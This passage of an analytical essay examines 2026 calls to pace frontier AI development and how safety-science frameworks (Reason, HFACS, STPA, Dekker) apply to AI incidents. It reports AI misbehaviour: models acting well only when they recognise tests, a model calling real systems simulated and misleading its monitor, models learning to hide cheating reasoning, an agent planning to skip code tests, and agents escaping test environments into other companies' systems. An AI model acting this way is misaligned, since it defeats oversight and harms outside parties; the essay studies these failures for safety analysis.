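In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes their situation much as Armstrong and colleagues had, citing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask their employers to slow down. Some of them, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had the power to slow their companies themselves. Competitive pressure did constrain them, but it also gave them a convenient excuse for not slowing down.

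By August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) had compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake, although the companies had no formal agreement. On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed putting independent evaluators inside every company, then coordinating with other developers in democracies, and eventually with China. According to the New Indian Express, the second step would need a waiver from competition law because rivals would be agreeing to limit their progress.

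*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In a pure race, the companies just behind the leader would have no reason to agree. But a company can endorse a slower pace without giving up much. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, while Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public.

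Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In the race model, too, the leader has the most room for caution, so Anthropic's call could be sincere and still protect its lead.

Governments were less willing. Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". The newsletter writer Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times treated the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Both reactions show what Armstrong and colleagues call high enmity, which makes a race more dangerous.

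On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed an accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord was voluntary, and its reported terms set no limit on the pace of development. It might help a company notice its own errors, but two companies could both follow it and still race each other.

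Some companies also profit from the race without competing in it. Nvidia sells chips to many of the competitors, so it gains when they spend more. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Congress late in the year. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, relays reports that Huang mostly said he did not know or could not recall. Such answers give outsiders little basis for judging his views on pacing.

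### Companies that slowed down alone

Anthropic later went beyond endorsement and postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, and moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security. Around the same time OpenAI and Google released new models, listed in Mowshowitz's *AI #196* as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini Neon.

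A company in a pure race would not delay. The delay is better evidence against such a race than OpenAI's August pause, which followed a serious incident. It is also some evidence against the idea that only a company with a comfortable lead slows down, since OpenAI was close behind.

The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to recover some of the lost time. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on 19 November, so it did not need a new model to attract that money. Amodei warned that the company would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January. An extension would be stronger evidence of restraint, particularly if a rival had overtaken Anthropic by then.

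Amodei does not think such choices are enough. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," he wrote. His proposed law would require companies to assess the risks before each new round of training, and would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

### Measuring a shared limit

In November Pachocki proposed basing a common speed limit on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. Leading developers would agree not to go below a set score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* gives OpenAI's figures as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its newest models. Perplexity as usually defined cannot be below 1, so these figures must use a different scale. Pachocki did not name a first limit, and no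 binding deal existed.

He conceded that perplexity does not directly measure the tasks people care about, and that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Companies could therefore stay within the limit and keep racing in other ways. Rasmussen had warned that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

Publishing the scores could even make things worse, because they reveal capability, and Armstrong and colleagues found that such information increases the danger when teams are still racing. But they also recognised that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. The scores are therefore most useful, and least risky, as part of a binding deal.

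Checking compliance would be difficult in any case. According to The New Indian Express, the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators with access to the companies could tell the difference, but the United States and China would each have to accept them.

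Any one developer can also spoil an agreement that depends on everyone. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, where the most reluctant member decides for the group. A national law avoids the problem within one country, but still leaves companies there fearing that foreign competitors will overtake them.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges that fear. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on the computing power used for training would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. In the race model, each team's capability is independent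 of the others', so slowing one team does not slow the rest. If the estimate is roughly right, the United States could impose a limit without waiting for China to agree, though the gap would close faster if Chinese developers depend less on American models than ChinaTalk believes.

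## Where the categories of error and violation fit AI badly

If every company in a race is careful and follows its own rules, none of them commits an error or a violation. Reason's categories can also fit badly inside a single AI company. He developed them from the work of pilots, nurses and reactor crews, whose equipment has no aims of its own and whose professions have had decades to learn what is safe.

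### Rules for a technology nobody fully understands

Calling an act a violation makes most sense when people know what the safe practice is. British Rail's shunters, for example, broke a rule based on a known danger. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how to develop a very capable AI model safely. A company could follow its whole framework and still do something reckless, or break a rule that never protected anyone.

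Older technologies were not so different. The British sociologist Brian Wynne argued in his 1988 article "Unruly technology", as summarised in *Как объяснить технологические аварии* (Кузнецов and Руденко, 2021), that engineers and operators develop ways of working first and the rules follow. As engineers and operators adapt to local demands, their practice can come to contradict the official procedure, which sometimes leads to an accident.

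Wynne's example is an explosion near Lancaster in May 1984. Kletz (2009), in *What Went Wrong?*, describes the site, a station at Abbeystead that pumped water from one river to another through a tunnel. Sixteen people died, most of them local residents on a visit. The official procedure was to keep a valve shut and flush silt from the tunnel every few weeks. Flushing muddied the river for days, and anglers complained, so the operators left the valve open and let the silt drain slowly. A large void formed in the tunnel, and methane from underground coal deposits collected there. When the pumps started, the water pushed the gas into the valve house, where it ignited.

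The operators deliberately departed from the procedure, so this was a violation by Reason's definition. But the procedure was about silt, and neither the operators nor the experts knew about the methane. Enforcing the procedure would probably have prevented the explosion, even though it was not written for that purpose.

Wynne's case shows that AI is not the first technology whose users lacked a reliable safe practice. The parallel is weaker for the underlying science, because people had long known that methane seeps out of coal and can explode, and somebody could have applied that knowledge to the tunnel. AI developers cannot turn to a related profession that knows how to check the aims of a very capable model.

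*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes a closer parallel, the "epistemic accident", which results from an engineering belief that is logical and well founded but wrong. In April 1988 Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. One flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the metal skin into 10-inch panels with straps around them, so that a tear would open one small flap and release the pressure safely. Engineers also believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. The investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, but the airline replied that it had met every requirement.

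In Reason's terms, Boeing's engineers made a mistake. The usual remedies for mistakes, training and better procedures, would not have helped, because training would have taught them the same belief. Downer thinks such accidents are more likely in highly innovative systems, which suggests that AI companies should expect some of their well-founded beliefs to fail.

We can still know that some practices are unsafe without knowing which are safe. Running hacking tests on a network that nobody has checked is unsafe on any theory of AI. A company can also break a numerical limit it sets for itself, as xAI apparently did with its limit on lying, whether or not the limit was well chosen. The category of violation therefore works for written rules and obviously bad practice, but it does not help anyone decide whether to train a model when no rule covers the danger.

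### A weakness that can respond to the test

Latent conditions stay the same during an inspection. The couplings on British Rail's wagons, for example, were just as short when an inspector was present. But a misaligned model might behave well whenever it recognised a test, and so hide the weakness the test was supposed to find.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the situations it treats as real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, testers who run 200 will see it misbehave about once and estimate a rate of 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true figure. If they run 2,000, they will see about ten cases and reach the same estimate. More testing time would have helped with GPT-4o, but here it would narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to the true rate.

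The 2026 incidents showed the opposite danger, in which a model treats real people's systems as part of an exercise. Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated while reaching real systems, and this description also misled the monitor reading its reasoning.

Training can also teach models to hide what they do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers strongly penalised models for reasoning about cheating, and the models could learn to hide the behaviour. A developer who saw the reasoning improve might wrongly conclude that the cheating had stopped.

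The best reply to this objection is that people also behave better when someone is watching. Drivers slow down near a police car, so a hidden camera measures their usual speed more accurately. AI developers can compare a model's conduct in tests with its conduct in ordinary use. If it misbehaves much more often in ordinary use, the tests are missing some of its misbehavior, whatever the reason.

This comparison would not catch a model that misbehaves only in the rare circumstances where it has a real chance of succeeding. Reason's cheese slices also describe such a model poorly, because an agent that searches for a way out does not wait for the holes to line up. OpenAI's agents found another route within days of the company closing the first. A defence against such agents has to assume, as computer security already does, that something will try each layer in turn.

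### When an agent breaks its instructions

An AI agent can act against the instructions of the people it works for. Whether that counts as a violation depends on whether the definition requires a person who understands the rule and chooses to break it.

Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to connect an act like this to the conditions behind it. HFACS sorts the causes of an accident into four levels, which the hypothetical AI company could also use.

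| Level in HFACS | At the invented AI company |
|---|---|
| Organizational influences | Executives cut the testing team a year earlier |
| Unsafe supervision | A manager schedules a hacking test with no monitoring |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The test network has an open connection |
| Unsafe acts | An agent uses the connection to enter another company's systems |

HFACS builds on Reason's work and divides unsafe acts into errors and violations. Ezell and colleagues drew on it and similar methods to propose a framework for agents, which has three kinds of cause. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. System and contextual factors lead to cognitive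 errors.

Tracing the failure to something a person did works well for many incidents. In one, an agent made changes that left a user's computer unusable, but the user had given it enough access to do so. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations, because someone had changed its standing instructions. Grok was following its instructions, so the fault lay with the change.

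The framework fits less well when an agent plans to break a rule. During an evaluation, one of OpenAI's agents wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. Violations are not one of the framework's three categories, so an investigator would probably have to classify this plan as a cognitive error, just like a misread instruction. But clearer wording may fix a misreading, while an agent that cheats because training rewarded it for cheating needs different rewards.

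An investigator could look for the difference between errors and violations without settling whether a model has intentions. Suppose a developer gives an agent the same task 200 times and forbids internet access in half of the runs. If the agent goes online in 40 of the 100 unrestricted runs and in 40 of the restricted ones, the rule had no effect, perhaps because the agent misread or overlooked it. If it goes online in 40 unrestricted runs but only four restricted ones, it usually follows the rule, so those four look more like violations. The developer should read the agent's reasoning in both cases, since an agent that understood the rule and always ignored it would also go online in 40 restricted runs.

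The word "violation" can describe a model's conduct, as long as it does not transfer responsibility to the model. Nobody can fine a model, and retraining it is closer to redesigning a machine than to punishing a worker. OpenAI created the conditions for a situational violation by giving its agents tasks that none of its models had ever solved and forbidding them to leave the test environment. Whether OpenAI also committed a violation depends on whether its staff knowingly broke a rule of their own.

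Investigators can separate the agent's conduct from the developer's only if they have records. Ezell and colleagues note that current databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. They recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give investigators access on request. The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice called for root cause analysis, but the EU had not explained how to do it.

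### Learning from an accident that happens only once

Safety science depends heavily on learning from accidents. Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". The Aloha aircraft landed, so investigators could examine the fuselage and engineers could correct their beliefs about other aircraft. If an AI accident permanently took control away from people, or killed most of them, nobody would be able to make such corrections afterward.

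Downer helps to show how serious this objection is by contrasting epistemic accidents with the "normal accidents" of the American sociologist Charles Perrow, in which small faults combine by chance. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a blocked filter, closed backup valves, a tag that covered a warning light and a stuck relief valve together led to a meltdown. The same combination is unlikely to happen again, so engineers learn little from such an accident. An epistemic accident is likely to recur because every similar design relies on the same false belief, so engineers can learn a lot from it. If AI accidents are mostly epistemic, the field will have the most to learn from the kind of accident it most needs to avoid.

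People may learn the lessons from smaller accidents first. Reason called harmless errors "free lessons", and OpenAI and Anthropic changed their tests because of the breaches of 2026, which caused no catastrophe. Preventing many AI incidents may not require new science. The introduction to the extract from Kletz attributes most accidents to old mistakes that people repeat because they did not learn from them or forgot them. An open connection that nobody checked is such a mistake, and chemical engineers could have suggested how to prevent it.

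Companies also have to share the lessons. According to Кузнецов and Руденко, Wynne warned that when engineers hide faults from the public, only their own company learns from them. Anthropic benefited from such sharing when OpenAI disclosed an incident, which led Anthropic to search its own records and find incidents there.

People can learn about a large accident from a small one only if both have the same cause. A company that fixes its network connections after a small accident learns little about a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction. A clean record would not help much either. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 per release, a company would need about 3,000 releases without one (0.999^3,000 is about 0.05). That calculation also assumes that every model carries the same risk, but each new model is more capable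 than the last. For dangers of this kind, developers have to rely on analysis done before an accident happens.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified, because the danger comes from how the components interact. She therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system and rejects looking for a failed part or a person who erred. Testing an AI model on its own can show that the model is reliable, but not that the system around it is safe.

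Kroll and colleagues apply this view to an algorithm that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from how much their care had cost. Less money is spent on Black patients for the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias, and the software worked as designed. Reason would call choosing cost as the measure a mistake, but that label does not explain why a sensible-looking measure went wrong in this particular health system.

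Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process, which may be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. For each action a controller can take, they ask four questions about how it could become unsafe, and finally they work out what might cause each unsafe action. If the action is stopping a test when agents leave their limits, the answers at the invented company might be these:

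| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | Staff trace an alert to a known test and let the test run |
| Taking it causes a hazard | Staff shut the system down in a way that erases the agents' messages |
| It comes too late or in the wrong order | Staff stop the test after agents have entered another company's systems |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | Staff restart the test before anyone knows why the agents left |

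OpenAI's staff did something close to each of these in the summer of 2026. That is easy to see afterwards, and analysts might not have listed all four in May. But the questions did not require anyone to know what agents would do, or whether the staff would be careless, rushed or dishonest.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that AI companies' safety frameworks described workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. He applied STPA to a published scenario involving an AI agent that its developer could not trust, and concluded that it can find causes that less structured methods may miss. One scenario is not enough to tell how often this would happen. There is some evidence from ordinary software, where two Google engineers spent five months part-time on an STPA analysis. They found defects and judged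 that catching them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But they were evaluating their own work, and they knew which incidents had happened.

STPA is a good reply to several of the objections above. It can be applied without a past accident, and it can treat a model as a controller whose actions may be unsafe. But it does not replace the distinction between errors and violations. Once analysts know that a manager might restart a test too early, the company still has to decide whether to give that manager better information or take the decision away. The right choice depends partly on why the manager would restart the test early.

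Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when it concerns hypothetical future inventions. They argue that this framing distracts from how real systems cause harm, and that AI is less novel than its developers believe. They also criticise safety research that concentrates on the model, such as training it to behave well or probing it for known failures, for neglecting rushed work, poor incentives and weak internal controls.

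The paper's criticism of narrow technical fixes is convincing. The breach of Hugging Face involved a shared software service, missing monitors and unclear rules about whom to tell, as well as the agents. The paper's rejection of future risks is harder to defend, because safety engineers routinely study accidents that have not happened yet. Leveson's method starts with a list of losses, which can include very large ones. The paper's objection is stronger against vague predictions of doom than against an analysis that names a system, a hazard and the people who could prevent it.

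### Who decides what was a violation

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects to the categories for a different reason. Organizations that want a "just culture", which balances learning from incidents with holding people accountable, usually try to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) argues that guilt depends on the language people use to describe an act and is not a fixed property of the act, so the important question is who gets to draw the line.

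The *Challenger* inquiry supports him. In 1985 NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after serious O-ring damage, and a manager waived it before each remaining flight that year. The commission's members took "waive" to mean "ignore" and saw a violation. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, found that at NASA a waiver was a signed document that recorded an extra review and allowed an exception. Similarly, Feynman compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, but "acceptable risk" was a standard term from a procedure that NASA had written before the first shuttle flight.

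People can also choose a label that suits them. In 2008 the American car-safety regulator, NHTSA, reported that drivers were the "critical reason" for 94 per cent of crashes. Кузнецов and Руденко trace this figure to a method from the 1970s that allowed only one critical reason per crash, the last failure in the chain. The regulator warned that a critical reason was not the same as a cause. Journalists dropped the warning, and companies developing self-driving cars used the figure to argue for replacing human drivers. An AI company has a similar choice when it first describes an incident. Anthropic initially described one as an "operational failure" rather than misalignment, but later withdrew that description.

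Dekker's argument does not make every label arbitrary. Vaughan could establish from NASA's documents that the waivers followed the rules. Precise rules also leave less room for argument. A limit of 50 per cent on a named test leaves little to interpret, whereas Google's phrase "a material increase in performance" leaves a lot. Developers could leave even less open to dispute by stating before a release what would count as a breach and who would judge it.

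The choice of judge matters most when the wording of a company's rules is unclear, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. California's SB 53 gives the state some say in such cases, but the state would still judge the company by rules the company wrote.
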